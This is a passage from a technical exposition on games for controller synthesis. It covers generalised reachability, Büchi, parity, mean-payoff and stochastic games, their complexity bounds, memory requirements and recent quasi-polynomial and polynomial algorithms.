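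The environment wins from positions 0 and 1 by opening the door if the robot waits and closing it if the robot goes. A robot that always waits never passes through the door, even though it is open at every step, and a robot that goes collides. This strategy doesn't break the assumption, since from position 0 the environment closes the door only once.

This game also shows why ∀X ∃Y is too weak. For any fixed timetable of the door, the robot can succeed by going at the first step when the door is open, which is the third at the latest. But the environment reacts to the robot, so no timetable is fixed in advance. Knowing the environment's rule doesn't help the robot, as expected from the result of Abadi and colleagues.

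So the order of moves is part of the specification. Engineers call a machine whose output may depend on the current input a Mealy machine, and one that must choose its output before seeing the current input a Moore machine. Bloem and colleagues note that one can convert between them by shifting the outputs by one step in the specification. In the door example, the robot's move would then have to suit the door's state in the previous step. If the door stays open for at least two steps every time it opens, a robot that commits first can wait until it sees the door open and go through in the next step, which will be the fourth at the latest.

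If we drop the assumption that the door never stays closed for three steps, the count no longer matters, and positions 0, 1 and 2 merge into one. That position has edges to "open" and "closed", and from "closed" the robot can only wait or collide. Even if the robot sees the door first, the attractor contains only "delivered" and "open", because the environment can keep the door closed forever. The robot can still avoid every collision by waiting, so it wins the safety game but cannot guarantee delivery.

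A weaker assumption is that whenever the door is closed, it eventually opens. The one-line program still delivers the parcel under this assumption, but it may take arbitrarily many steps. We cannot express the assumption by deleting edges, because the door may still stay closed for any finite number of steps. We have to put it into the winning condition instead. The robot wins if it delivers the parcel, or if it never collides and the door eventually stays closed forever.

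### Does the environment want the controller to fail?

In the game where the robot commits first, the environment closes the door only to make the robot fail. Bruyère writes in *Synthesis of Equilibria in Infinite-Duration Games on Graphs* that a fully antagonistic environment is "most often a bold abstraction of reality". Real environments contain users, other programs and other machines with aims of their own. Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2020) write in *The Complexity of Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Quantitative Reachability Games* that some tasks therefore have no solution against a hostile opponent, even though some strategy succeeds against every rational opponent.

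Suppose a warehouse controls the door and also wants the parcel delivered. The arena is unchanged, so in the zero-sum analysis the environment still wins when the robot commits first. But if the warehouse closed the door on the robot, it would block the delivery it wants. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives* (Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) uses a similarly small game in which both players have the same target and neither can force the token into it.

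The most conservative reply is to keep the opponent hostile and state what it will not do. The rule about three closed steps is such an assumption. It removes edges from an arena with a few more positions, and solving the game still takes time linear in the size of that arena. An assumption that something happens again and again, such as the door opening, requires repeated attractor computations, which still take polynomial time for a reachability goal. In Pnueli's example, an arbiter hands a shared resource to one of two clients at a time, and a client keeps it until it gives it back. Unless we assume that clients release the resource, one can hold it forever, so the specification that both get served is unrealizable.

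Assumptions bring two risks. First, they may be wrong. If we assume that the door is always open, the algorithm returns a robot that goes ahead without checking, and it collides with the first closed door it meets. Second, the robot may be able to make an assumption fail. A specification of the form "if the assumption holds, deliver the parcel" is also true when the assumption fails, so if the robot could break the assumption by holding the door shut for three steps, it would satisfy the specification without delivering anything.

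Assume-admissible synthesis derives the assumption from the environment's own goal. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one, and a strategy is admissible if no other dominates it. The controller only has to succeed against admissible strategies. In the warehouse, a strategy that closes the door on a moving robot is dominated by one that opens it there and otherwise plays the same, so the robot can go at once. If the environment is a single player with a reachability goal, the method takes polynomial time. An attractor computation finds the positions from which the environment can force its goal, and a graph search finds those from which it could reach the goal with the controller's help. An admissible environment never moves from a better kind of position to a worse one. The remaining conditions concern what happens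 infinitely often, and repeated attractor computations can handle them.

Rational synthesis treats the environment as several players, each with a goal. The controller commits to its program first, and the other players then settle into a Nash equilibrium among themselves, where none of them gains by changing only their own strategy. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader announces a strategy and followers respond.

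Bruyère gives an example with one follower, who moves first and can end the game, giving the follower 1 and the leader 0. Otherwise the leader chooses between an outcome that gives the leader 2 and the follower 0, and one that gives each of them 1. If the leader announces the second choice, the follower gets 1 whether or not the game continues. A friendly follower lets the leader choose, and an unfriendly one ends the game. Cooperative rational synthesis assumes the friendly response, while the adversarial version requires a program that succeeds against every equilibrium response.

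If the shared outcome is worth 2 to the follower instead of 1, the follower has a reason to let a leader committed to that outcome choose, and the leader gets 1. The leader still gets nothing in the only Nash equilibrium, because a leader who had not committed would take the outcome worth 2 to itself. Committing to a program in advance can therefore be an advantage, and engineers commit a controller in this way when they install it before operation begins.

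For reachability goals and a fixed number of players, Bruyère and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for the adversarial version in which responses are subgame perfect equilibria. These must remain equilibria after every history, which excludes threats that a player would have no reason to carry out. The same polynomial bound was already known for Nash equilibria. When the number of players can grow, the general algorithm of Bruyère and colleagues takes time doubly exponential in that number. The setting also becomes harder if players care about speed. Brihaye and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some subgame perfect equilibrium keeps each player's number of steps within given bounds.

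These methods give a weaker guarantee than a zero-sum win, which holds against every environment, including rational ones whose aims have been guessed wrongly. The robot that goes at once is safe only if the warehouse's objective really is to receive the parcel. If the door closes to save heat, or because a sensor has failed, the robot collides with it. Weather and broken hardware have no aims, so a hostile opponent remains the natural model for them.

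Stackelberg-Pareto synthesis is a variant that treats an environment of cooperating components as one follower with several targets. The follower may respond with any Pareto-optimal play, meaning that no other play available against the leader's strategy is at least as good for every target and better for one. Brihaye, Bruyère and Reghem (2023), in *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis with Quantitative Reachability Objectives*, prove that the leader's problem is NEXPTIME-complete when all players want to keep costs low. It was already known to be NEXPTIME-complete when players only care about which targets they visit. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that certificates may be exponentially long and checking them may take exponential time. It contains EXPTIME, so the leader's problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, even though the arena is explicit and both players see everything. The difficulty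 comes from the number of targets. Bruyère reports that when this number is fixed and players only care about which targets they visit, the time grows only polynomially with the arena.

Memoryless strategies are also no longer enough. In an example by Brihaye and colleagues, the leader owns a vertex with a loop and must go round it once before moving on. If the leader moves on immediately, the follower has a play that reaches one target at cost 3 without visiting the leader's target, and no other play beats it. Going round the loop raises that cost to 4. Another play also reaches the follower's target at cost 4 and visits a second target, so the follower no longer has a reason to choose the play that hurts the leader.

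## What happens when several targets must all be reached?

Specifications often require several things to happen. For example, a robot may have to visit the post room, the kitchen and the charging station. A generalised reachability game has k target sets F₁, …, Fₖ. Reach wins a play if the token visits at least one vertex of every set, in any order, and Avoid wins otherwise.

Reach may be able to force the token into each set separately and still lose. Suppose the token starts on a Reach vertex s with edges to x and y, and the target sets are {x} and {y}. If x and y lead back to s, Reach visits one and then the other. If x and y have only loops, Reach can get to either of them but never to both. For two disjoint target sets, the exercise sheet *Games and controller synthesis* gives the winning region as

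Attr( (F₁ ∩ Attr(F₂)) ∪ (F₂ ∩ Attr(F₁)) )

where Attr(X) is the attractor of X. Reach has to force the token into a vertex of one set from which the other set is still forceable. Memoryless strategies no longer suffice either. Even when x and y lead back to s, a memoryless Reach goes to the same one every time.

### A copy of the arena for each set of visited targets

To choose the next move, a player needs to know only where the token is and which target sets it has already visited. *The surprising complexity of generalized reachability games* (Fijalkow and Horn, 2010) therefore constructs a larger arena whose vertices are pairs (v, S), where S records the visited sets. An edge u→v of the original arena becomes an edge from (u, S) to (v, S′), where S′ is S plus every target set that contains v. The game on the larger arena is an ordinary reachability game, since Reach wins the original game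 exactly when Reach can force the token to a pair in which S contains all k sets.

In the example, a winning play runs through (s, none), (x, {1}), (s, {1}) and (y, {1, 2}). The larger arena has several copies of s, so a memoryless strategy on it can go to x the first time and to y the second.

There are up to 2^k copies, and the attractor algorithm takes time proportional to 2^k · (n + m). The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in k, meaning that the running time is a function of k times a fixed polynomial in the size of the arena. Ten target sets give 1,024 copies, which is manageable, but forty give about a trillion.

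### Formulas as arenas

No algorithm can avoid this growth in general unless P equals PSPACE. Fijalkow and Horn prove this by turning the formula game from the first section, in which Verifier and Falsifier set variables in turn, into a generalised reachability game. Take the formula

∀x ∃y (x or y) and (not x or not y)

It is true, because whatever value x has, y can take the opposite one. The arena has a choice vertex for each variable, followed by one vertex for each value:

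| Vertex | Owner | Edges lead to |
|---|---|---|
| choose x | Avoid | x, not x |
| x, not x | either | choose y |
| choose y | Reach | y, not y |
| y, not y | either | end |
| end | either | end |

Avoid chooses the value of each ∀ variable, and Reach chooses the value of each ∃ variable. Each clause becomes a target set containing its literals, so here F₁ = {x, y} and F₂ = {not x, not y}. If Avoid moves to x, this visits F₁, and Reach moves to "not y" to visit F₂. If Avoid moves to "not x", Reach moves to y. If the formula began ∃y ∀x instead, Reach would have to choose first, and Avoid could give x the same value as y, leaving one of the two sets unvisited.

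In every play, the players pick one value for each variable, and the play visits a target set exactly when those values make the corresponding clause true. They choose in the order of the quantifiers, so Reach wins exactly when the formula is true. The arena has three vertices per variable and one final vertex, so the reduction takes polynomial time, and its only cycle is the loop at the final vertex. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete even when every clause has three literals, so generalised reachability is PSPACE-hard even when every target set has three vertices.

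### Why polynomial memory is enough

The larger arena may have exponentially many vertices, but Reach never needs exponentially many moves to win. The set S of visited targets can only grow, and from any winning position Reach can force it to grow while keeping a winning position. Until S grows, the token stays inside one copy of the arena, which has n vertices, so forcing S to grow takes at most n moves. S can grow at most k times, so Reach can win within n·k moves. With 100 vertices and 40 target sets, that is 4,000 moves, although the larger arena has about 10^14 vertices.

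An algorithm can therefore search the lines of play up to length n·k in polynomial memory, as for the formula game, so the problem is in PSPACE and hence PSPACE-complete.

The problem gets easier when one player owns every vertex. If Reach owns them all, it is NP-complete, because a winning path of length at most n·k is a short certificate and formulas with only ∃ give the hardness. If Avoid owns them all, the problem is polynomial. Avoid can pick one set to miss before the game starts, so it's enough to check whether the starting vertex lies in the attractor of every Fᵢ. *Generalised Reachability Games Revisited* (Bose, Paul and colleagues, 2025) shows that this case is NL-complete, the same complexity as finding a path in a directed graph.

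### Could the factor 2^k shrink?

When Reach owns every vertex, the reduction turns a 3-SAT formula into a game with one target set per clause, so an algorithm that is much faster in k would also be much faster for 3-SAT. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this ruled out any running time of a polynomial multiplied by 2^(o(k)), where o(k) stands for anything that grows more slowly than k. The hypothesis was refuted in autumn 2026, so the argument no longer rules out such running times.

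A slightly weaker lower bound survives if the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 is true. This hypothesis, which Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) revisit in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, states that no algorithm decides formulas of length L in time 2^(L^c) for any constant c below 1. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because their exponent is n·log log n/√(log n), which is smaller than n but larger than n^c for every such c. Brunner and colleagues also prove a general rule for reductions from 3-SAT that applies to the game. It implies that, under the hypothesis, no algorithm solves the game in time bounded by a polynomial multiplied by 2^(k^c) for any constant c below 1.

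The refutation changes nothing in practice. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), when there are as many clauses as variables, even an improved version of the algorithm becomes faster than the best earlier methods for counting satisfying assignments only at about 2^420 clauses.

### How much the players must remember

If Reach can win, it can always do so with 2^k − 1 memory states, one for each possible set S of targets already reached except the full set, since the game is then over. Fijalkow and Horn show that some games require this many states.

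The arena is shaped like a flower with k petals. From the centre, Avoid picks a petal. At petal i, Reach either visits set i and returns to the centre, or visits every set except i and stops there. Reach wins by returning the first time Avoid picks a given petal and stopping the second time, which requires remembering the petals picked so far.

Suppose Reach's strategy has fewer than 2^k − 1 memory states. Each state has a stopping set, the petals at which Reach would stop. There are 2^k − 1 sets of petals that leave out at least one petal, so some such set X is not the stopping set of any state. Avoid always picks a petal that is in exactly one of X and Reach's current stopping set. If the petal is in X, Reach returns to the centre, having visited only targets that belong to petals in X. If the petal is outside X, Reach stops there without ever having visited that petal's target. If Reach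 never stops, the targets of all petals outside X stay unvisited.

Avoid needs less memory than Reach. If Avoid can win after the token has visited the sets in S, the same moves also win after it has visited only some of them. Avoid can therefore overestimate S, and at each vertex it only needs to remember one of the maximal sets S from which it still wins. None of these contains another, so there are at most C(k, ⌊k/2⌋) of them at each vertex. For k = 10, the bound is 252 memory states for Avoid, compared with 1,023 for Reach.

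This bound is also exact. Suppose there are k = 2p + 1 target sets, and Reach chooses any p of them to visit, then Avoid chooses any p, then Reach chooses any p again. Avoid must choose the same p sets that Reach chose first, because otherwise at most p sets remain unvisited and Reach can visit them all.

### The size of the target sets

These bounds allow target sets of any size. With small sets, both the running time and the memory can drop sharply:

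| Largest target set | Two players | Reach owns every vertex | Memory Reach may need | Memory Avoid may need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one vertex | polynomial | polynomial | k | 2 |
| two vertices | open, between P and PSPACE | polynomial | at least 2^(⌊k/2⌋+1) − 1 | at least 6 if k ≥ 6 |
| no limit | PSPACE-complete, already at three | NP-complete, already at three | 2^k − 1 | C(k, ⌊k/2⌋) |

Suppose every target set is a single vertex tᵢ. If there are two targets and Reach cannot force the token from either one to the other, Avoid wins by waiting until the token visits one of them and then keeping it away from the other forever. If there is no such pair, the targets can be ordered so that Reach can force the token from each to the next. Reach then wins from every vertex that lies in the attractors of all the targets, by visiting the targets in this order.

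The 2025 paper extends this method to games that also have a few larger sets. The algorithm works through the single-vertex targets in order and records visits only to the larger sets. With p single-vertex targets and q larger sets, it takes time proportional to m·p·2^q. For a thousand single vertices and five larger sets, that is 32,000·m, whereas the general construction could need 2^1005 copies of the arena. The time is polynomial as long as q grows no faster than the logarithm of the arena's size.

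### Sets of two vertices

The reduction from quantified formulas doesn't prove hardness for target sets of size two, because formulas with two literals per clause can be decided in polynomial time. But the game is more general than these formulas, since its arena may have cycles and paths of any shape. In their July 2026 article, which combines the 2010 and 2025 results, Bose and colleagues call the size-two case "the major remaining open problem".

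If Reach owns every vertex, the problem can be written as a set of clauses. Each target vertex gets a true-or-false variable that records whether Reach plans to visit it. Each set {a, b} gives the clause "a or b", and each pair of target vertices with no path between them in either direction gives the clause "not both". In a satisfying assignment, the planned vertices are therefore pairwise connected and can be put in an order where each leads to the next, which gives a winning path. Every clause has two literals, so this is a 2-SAT problem, which takes polynomial time.

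With two players, the hope was that Avoid needs only a fixed amount of memory. Christof Löding had found a game with four sets of two vertices in which Avoid needs four memory states, and nobody could find one that needed more. Fijalkow (2018) conjectured in *Generalized reachability games* that four states always suffice, and two if the arena has no cycles. If a fixed number were enough, one could guess such a strategy for Avoid and build it into the arena, so that only Reach has choices. Deciding whether Reach wins that game is an NP problem, since copying the vertices for each memory state enlarges the target sets beyond two. The whole problem would then lie in coNP^NP, a class inside PSPACE that most theorists believe to be smaller.

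Neider (2026), in *Lower Bounds on Adam's Memory in Generalized Reachability Games with Target Sets*, refuted both conjectures in November. In the first of two games with cycles, Reach chooses a path to a vertex c and can leave exactly one of five sets unvisited. Each of Avoid's five moves at c leads to loops back to c that never meet one particular set but let Reach visit any other. If Reach left out set i, Avoid must choose the move that rules out set i every time play reaches c, because any other move lets Reach visit set i and win. Avoid must therefore remember which of the five sets Reach left out. The hard part is building such an arena when each set has only two vertices, because the loops have to reuse vertices from the paths into c. In a similar game with six sets, Avoid needs six memory states.

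In the arena without cycles, Reach takes one of three paths and then chooses which of two Avoid vertices comes next. Avoid's right moves at these two vertices depend on the path taken, so Avoid needs three memory states. Neider found the games by computer search and proved the bounds by hand. The counterexamples extend to every k ≥ 5 by adding target sets that every play visits at the start.

The coNP^NP idea can still work, because any bound on Avoid's memory that doesn't grow with k would be enough. Nobody knows whether this memory grows with k for sets of two vertices, even on arenas without cycles. The four-state conjecture is still open for k = 4, and the two-state conjecture for arenas without cycles is still open for k = 3 and k = 4.

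### Visiting as many sets as possible

When Reach cannot visit every set, it may still be worth visiting as many as possible. Reach can maximize either the number of sets it is sure to visit, or the number it can name in advance and be sure to visit. These two maximums can differ. Suppose Reach chooses between a vertex v, which is a target, and a vertex where Avoid picks one of two loops, each with two single-vertex targets found nowhere else. Reach can guarantee visits to two targets by letting Avoid pick, but can name only one target in advance, which is v.

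If Reach must name the sets before play begins, the problem's complexity is similar to that of the original. It can be solved in polynomial time when each set is a single vertex, and it is PSPACE-complete for sets of three vertices. For sets of two, it is NP-hard, and its exact complexity is open.

If Reach only has to visit a given number of targets, the problem is hard even when each target is a single vertex. Suppose Reach repeatedly names an edge of an undirected graph, and Avoid moves the token to one of its two ends. Avoid visits the fewest vertices by always choosing from a smallest vertex cover, a set of vertices that touches every edge, and Reach can force that many visits by naming every edge in turn. Reach can therefore guarantee more than c visits exactly when no cover of size c exists. Deciding whether such a cover exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether Reach can guarantee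 more than c visits is coNP-hard. The 2025 paper gave the result as NP-hardness, and the 2026 article states it as coNP-hardness. Whether the problem is in coNP is open.

When each target set has two vertices, deciding whether Reach can visit a given number of the sets is PSPACE-complete. The proof replaces each three-literal clause with ten clauses of at most two literals, using one extra variable that Reach sets at the end. Reach can satisfy seven of the ten if the original clause is true and at most six if it is false. The original formula is therefore true exactly when Reach can visit seven tenths of the target sets.

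## Are games still polynomial when they never end or involve chance?

In every game so far, Reach's task ends after finitely many moves. But many systems must keep working forever, such as an arbiter that keeps granting requests or a cleaning robot that keeps returning to its charger. Other systems depend on chance, such as a network that sometimes loses a message. Games of both kinds have polynomial-time algorithms as long as the arena is explicit and both players see everything. The simplest algorithm just repeats the attractor computation. Researchers looked for some of the others for more than thirty years and found them only in November 2026.

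### Visiting a target again and again

In a Büchi game, Reach wins a play if the token visits the target set T infinitely often. Forcing one visit is not enough. If b is the only target in the seven-vertex arena, Reach can move the token from a to b, but Avoid then moves it to t, where it stays forever.

The algorithm uses attractors for both players. Avoid's attractor of a set contains the vertices from which Avoid can force the token into that set, and the usual attractor algorithm computes it with the players' roles swapped.

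1. Compute Reach's attractor of T. Let U be the set of vertices outside it, from which Avoid can keep the token away from T forever. If U is empty, stop.
2. Compute Avoid's attractor of U, delete it from the arena, and return to step 1.

Reach wins from every vertex that remains at the end. Avoid has no edge out of the remaining set, because any Avoid vertex with such an edge would have been deleted as part of an attractor. Reach can therefore force a visit to T, take any edge that stays in the set, and force the next visit. Avoid wins from every deleted vertex by forcing the token into U and keeping it away from T. Reach may be able to escape to a vertex deleted in an earlier round, but Avoid wins from there too. Both strategies are memoryless.

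Take T = {b, d} in the same arena. Reach's attractor of T contains every vertex except t, so U = {t}. Avoid's attractor of {t} also contains b, because Avoid can play b→t. After the algorithm deletes t and b, Reach's attractor of the remaining target d contains a, c, d, e and f, so the algorithm stops. Reach wins from these five vertices by always returning to d, and loses from b even though b is a target.

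Each round takes time proportional to m. If a round deletes no target, the next round is the last. If such a round also deleted a vertex outside U, Reach could force the token from there into T before it entered U, while Avoid kept it inside the deleted set. The deleted set would then contain a target, which is a contradiction. The round therefore deletes only U, and Reach's attractor of T, which is everything else, stays intact. So there are at most |T| + 2 rounds, and the total time is at most proportional to n·m. In 2012, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Monika Henzinger found a different algorithm that takes time proportional to n², which is faster when the arena has many edges.

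### Parity games

A parity game generalises this condition. Every vertex has a whole number, its priority, and Reach wins a play if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. A Büchi game is a parity game with priority 2 on the targets and 1 elsewhere. With more priorities, a higher priority that occurs infinitely often overrides the lower ones. For example, suppose serving a customer has priority 2, a fault priority 3 and a full repair priority 4. A system that serves customers infinitely often still loses if faults also occur infinitely often, unless full repairs do too.

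In parity games too, from every vertex one of the players has a memoryless winning strategy. Synthesis from temporal logic can be reduced to solving a parity game, and so can checking a system against the modal μ-calculus, a logic with least and greatest fixed points like the ones that define attractors. Repeated attractor computations still solve parity games, but each additional priority adds a nested loop, so the time grows roughly like n^d for d priorities.

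### From priorities to weights

In a mean-payoff game, each edge has a positive or negative weight. Reach tries to maximize the long-run average of the weights, and Avoid tries to minimize it. If the running averages do not converge, the payoff is their lower limit. Memoryless strategies are again enough for both players. When both use them, the token eventually goes round a single cycle forever, and the payoff is the average weight on that cycle.

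A parity game with n vertices becomes a mean-payoff game if every edge leaving a vertex of priority p gets the weight (−n)^p. Marcin Jurdziński used this step in 1998. Suppose that in the seven-vertex arena d has priority 4, e has priority 3 and the other vertices have priority 1:

| Vertex | Priority | Weight of its edges |
|---|---|---|
| d | 4 | (−7)^4 = 2,401 |
| e | 3 | (−7)^3 = −343 |
| a, b, c, f, t | 1 | −7 |

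The cycle d→f→e→d has largest priority 4 and average (2,401 − 7 − 343)/3, or about 684. The cycle e→f→e has largest priority 3 and average −175, and the loop at t has average −7. Each average is positive if the cycle's largest priority is even and negative if it is odd. Reach owns e and chooses e→d, and Avoid can then do no better from d, e or f than the cycle with average 684. Reach wins the parity game from a, c, d, e and f, the same five vertices as in the Büchi game. From b and t, the average is −7.

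The signs always agree because one vertex of the largest priority outweighs all the others. A cycle has at most n vertices. If its largest priority p is even, at least one vertex contributes n^p, and each of the other n − 1 subtracts at most n^(p−1). The sum is therefore at least n^p − (n − 1)·n^(p−1) = n^(p−1), which is positive. If p is odd, the same calculation with the signs reversed shows that the sum is negative.

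This reduction takes polynomial time because the weights have few digits, even though their values are huge. With 100 vertices and priority 20, the largest weight is 10^40, which has only 41 digits. In 1996, Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson gave an algorithm for mean-payoff games whose running time is polynomial in the number of vertices and the values of the weights. It is fast for weights like 5 or 12, but takes time exponential in the length of the input for weights that come from a parity game.

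### From weights to coin tosses

In a discounted game, the weight of each move counts for less than the weight of the move before, by a fixed factor β between 0 and 1. Suppose β = ½ and there are two vertices. Reach owns p, with a loop of weight 0 and an edge to q of weight 3. Avoid owns q, with an edge to p of weight 0 and a loop of weight 9. The value of each vertex is the total that Reach can secure from it, and the values satisfy

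```
value(p) = max( 0 + ½·value(p),  3 + ½·value(q) )
value(q) = min( 0 + ½·value(p),  9 + ½·value(q) )
```

The only solution is value(p) = 4 and value(q) = 2. We can approach it by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand sides. For example, (0, 0) leads to (3, 0), then (3, 1.5), then (3.75, 1.5). Each application multiplies the largest error by at most β.

A mean-payoff game has almost the same value as a discounted game with β close to 1, if the discounted total is multiplied by 1 − β so that a play with constant weight w is worth w. If both players use memoryless strategies, this scaled total differs from the long-run average by at most 2n(1 − β)W, where W is the largest absolute weight. With 1 − β = 1/(4n³W), the difference is at most 1/(2n²). When the weights are whole numbers, the average on a cycle is a fraction with denominator at most n. Two different fractions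 of this kind are more than 1/n² apart, so rounding the scaled discounted value to the nearest one gives the exact average.

Applying the equations repeatedly is now very slow. For the parity game with weight 2,401, 1 − β is 1/3,294,172, so shrinking the error noticeably takes millions of applications. With 100 vertices and priority 20, it takes about 10^46.

The last reduction replaces weights with chance. A simple stochastic game is a reachability game with a third kind of vertex, where the outgoing edge is random, with fixed probabilities. The value of a vertex is the probability of reaching the target when both players play optimally. Suppose we make d a coin-toss vertex in the seven-vertex arena, so that a toss sends the token either to a, from which Reach wins, or to f. From f the token must eventually return to d unless the players move it between e and f forever, which Reach prevents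 by always playing e→d. Every toss that sends the token to f is therefore followed by another toss, and Reach wins with probability 1, although no fixed number of moves guarantees a win. If we then add a loop at f, Avoid can keep the token there the first time it arrives, and the value of d is ½.

A discounted game can be turned into a simple stochastic game by rescaling the weights to lie between 0 and 1 and placing a chance vertex on every edge. Rescaling changes all payoffs in the same way, so the best strategies stay the same. On an edge with rescaled weight s, the token continues along the edge with probability β, goes to the target with probability (1 − β)·s, and otherwise goes to a dead end. The token is still in play after h moves with probability β^h, so the probability of reaching the target is the sum of β^h·(1 − β)·s_h over all moves h, where s_h is the rescaled weight of move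 h, counting from 0. This sum is the discounted total of the rescaled weights multiplied by 1 − β.

Parity games reduce to mean-payoff games, which reduce to discounted games, which reduce to simple stochastic games, so an algorithm for any of these also solves those before it. With chance vertices, solving parity, mean-payoff or discounted games is polynomial-time equivalent to solving simple stochastic games. Gurvich and Miltersen proved this for mean-payoff games in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (2008), and Daniel Andersson and Miltersen extended it to discounted and parity games in 2009.

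### Thirty years between P and NP

Anne Condon proved in 1992 that deciding whether Reach can win a simple stochastic game with probability at least ½ is in both NP and coNP, the class of problems whose no-instances have short certificates. A certificate for "yes" is a memoryless strategy for Reach. Once we fix it, only Avoid's choices and the chance moves remain, and linear programming finds Avoid's best reply in polynomial time. A certificate for "no" is a memoryless strategy for Avoid. Parity, mean-payoff and discounted games reduce to simple stochastic games, so the corresponding questions about them are in both classes as well.

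If a problem in both NP and coNP were NP-complete, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists think unlikely. So these games were probably easier than NP-complete problems, but nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for them. Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues, in *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth*, count them among the rare combinatorial problems in this position. The best algorithms for the games with chance were randomised and took roughly e^√n expected time.

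The first progress came on parity games, which Cristian Calude and four coauthors solved in quasi-polynomial time in 2017, meaning that the exponent grows only like a power of log n for a game with n positions. With d priorities, their bound is about n^(log d). Their method turns the parity game into an ordinary reachability game on a larger arena, which the attractor algorithm solves.

Evidence that Reach is winning comes from a chain, which is a sequence of moments in a play such that the largest priority between each moment and the next is even. If a chain has more than n moments, two of them fall on the same vertex, so the token has gone round a closed walk whose largest priority is even. This cannot happen if Avoid plays a memoryless winning strategy. Reach therefore aims for a chain of more than n moments, and the new arena must record Reach's progress.

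Recording every chain would take far too much memory. Calude and colleagues keep at most one chain of each length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and for each chain they store only the largest priority seen since it ended. Two chains of the same length can merge into one of twice the length. They proved that this record is enough, because if Reach wins the parity game, Reach can also force the record to show a chain longer than n. With 1,000 vertices and 10 priorities, the record has ten entries with eleven possible contents each, so the new arena consists of at most 11^10, or about 26 billion, copies of the old one.

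The method depends on priorities and does not carry over to arbitrary weights. The bounds for mean-payoff and simple stochastic games did not improve for nine more years.

### Searching for a fixed point

The quasi-polynomial algorithms for these games appeared in October 2026. One of them treats the game purely as an equation. The right-hand sides in the example with p and q define a map F from pairs of numbers to pairs of numbers, and the game's values are the fixed point of F, the pair that F leaves unchanged. F is a contraction, meaning that if two points differ by at most D in each coordinate, then after applying F they differ by at most βD in each coordinate. The task is to find the fixed point without applying F 10^46 times.

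F brings every point closer to the fixed point, so it must move a point x in the right direction in the coordinate where x is farthest from the fixed point. It may move the other coordinates in the wrong direction. For example, the fixed point is (4, 2), and F maps (0, 1) to (3.5, 0). The first coordinate starts at distance 4 from its true value and moves toward it, while the second starts at distance 1 and moves away. An algorithm can compute all the directions but does not know the fixed point, so it cannot tell which coordinate is sure to move in the right direction.

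Xi Chen, Yuhao Li and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 2024 that a fixed point in d dimensions can be approximated to accuracy ε with a number of applications of the map proportional to d²·log(1/ε), but choosing where to apply the map took exponential time. According to Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, an earlier 2026 paper by Feodorov and Haslebacher gave the first subexponential algorithm for the whole computation, and with it the first deterministic subexponential algorithms for simple stochastic and mean-payoff games. The exponent in that algorithm's running time is proportional to √d·log d. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reduced it to a multiple of log² d.

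The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point. In each round, it moves one face of each opposite pair inward by an eighth of the side length, so the side length halves in just over five rounds. At least one face of each pair is safe to move, because the fixed point cannot be within an eighth of the side length of both. The algorithm only has to recognise when the fixed point is that close to one face, so that it can move the opposite one.

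To recognise this, the algorithm splits the coordinates into two halves, fixes one half at the centre of the box, and calls itself to solve the smaller problem for the other half. It then swaps the halves and repeats. Combining the two answers gives a very weak test, which is reliable only if the fixed point lies extremely close to a face. The algorithm strengthens this test with boosting, a machine-learning technique that combines many weak tests by vote and chooses later tests to focus on the cases earlier ones got wrong. Each call halves the dimension, so the recursion is only about log d levels deep.

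For games, the required accuracy has polynomially many digits, so the total time is at most 2^{O(log³ d)}, where d is the number of vertices. The method applies to any contraction of this type, including Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games, in which both players move at once, but it only approximates the values of those games.

In the same month, OpenAI released its own quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists them among 40 families of results in theoretical computer science that an unreleased OpenAI model produced. The algorithms use monotonicity, which means that raising the value of one vertex never lowers the value of another. One of them finds all vertices of nonnegative value in a mean-payoff game with chance vertices in L^(O(log L)) steps, where L is the length of the input.

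### Halving the gap between two strategies

A month later, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gave the polynomial-time algorithm for games without chance. It solves deterministic discounted games in a number of arithmetic operations that depends only on the size of the arena, not on the weights or on how close β is to 1.

The algorithm maintains a memoryless strategy for each player. For Reach's strategy, it computes low(v), the total that the strategy guarantees from each vertex v. This is a one-player problem because only Avoid still has choices, and low(v) is the total along some path of fewer than n moves followed by a cycle of at most n moves, repeated forever. For Avoid's strategy, it computes high(v), the largest total that Reach can get against it. The true value lies between low(v) and high(v). If low(v) = high(v) at every vertex,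 both strategies are optimal.

Otherwise let W be the largest gap between low and high at any vertex, let H = W/4, and let mid(v) be the midpoint between low(v) and high(v). The algorithm looks for a correction to the midpoints that satisfies the following equations:

```
gain(u→v) = weight(u→v) + β·mid(v) − mid(u)

corr(u)   = the largest  gain(u→v) + corr(v)  if Reach owns u,
            the smallest gain(u→v) + corr(v)  if Avoid owns u,
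            cut off below at −H and above at H
```

The gain of an edge from u is how much better the move turns out than the midpoint mid(u) predicts. The corrected lower and upper bounds at u are mid(u) + corr(u) − H and mid(u) + corr(u) + H, so they are 2H apart, which is half the old gap W. If Reach owns u and the corrected lower bound exceeds low(u), Reach switches to the edge that gives the largest sum. If Avoid owns u and the corrected upper bound is below high(u), Avoid switches to the edge that gives the smallest sum.

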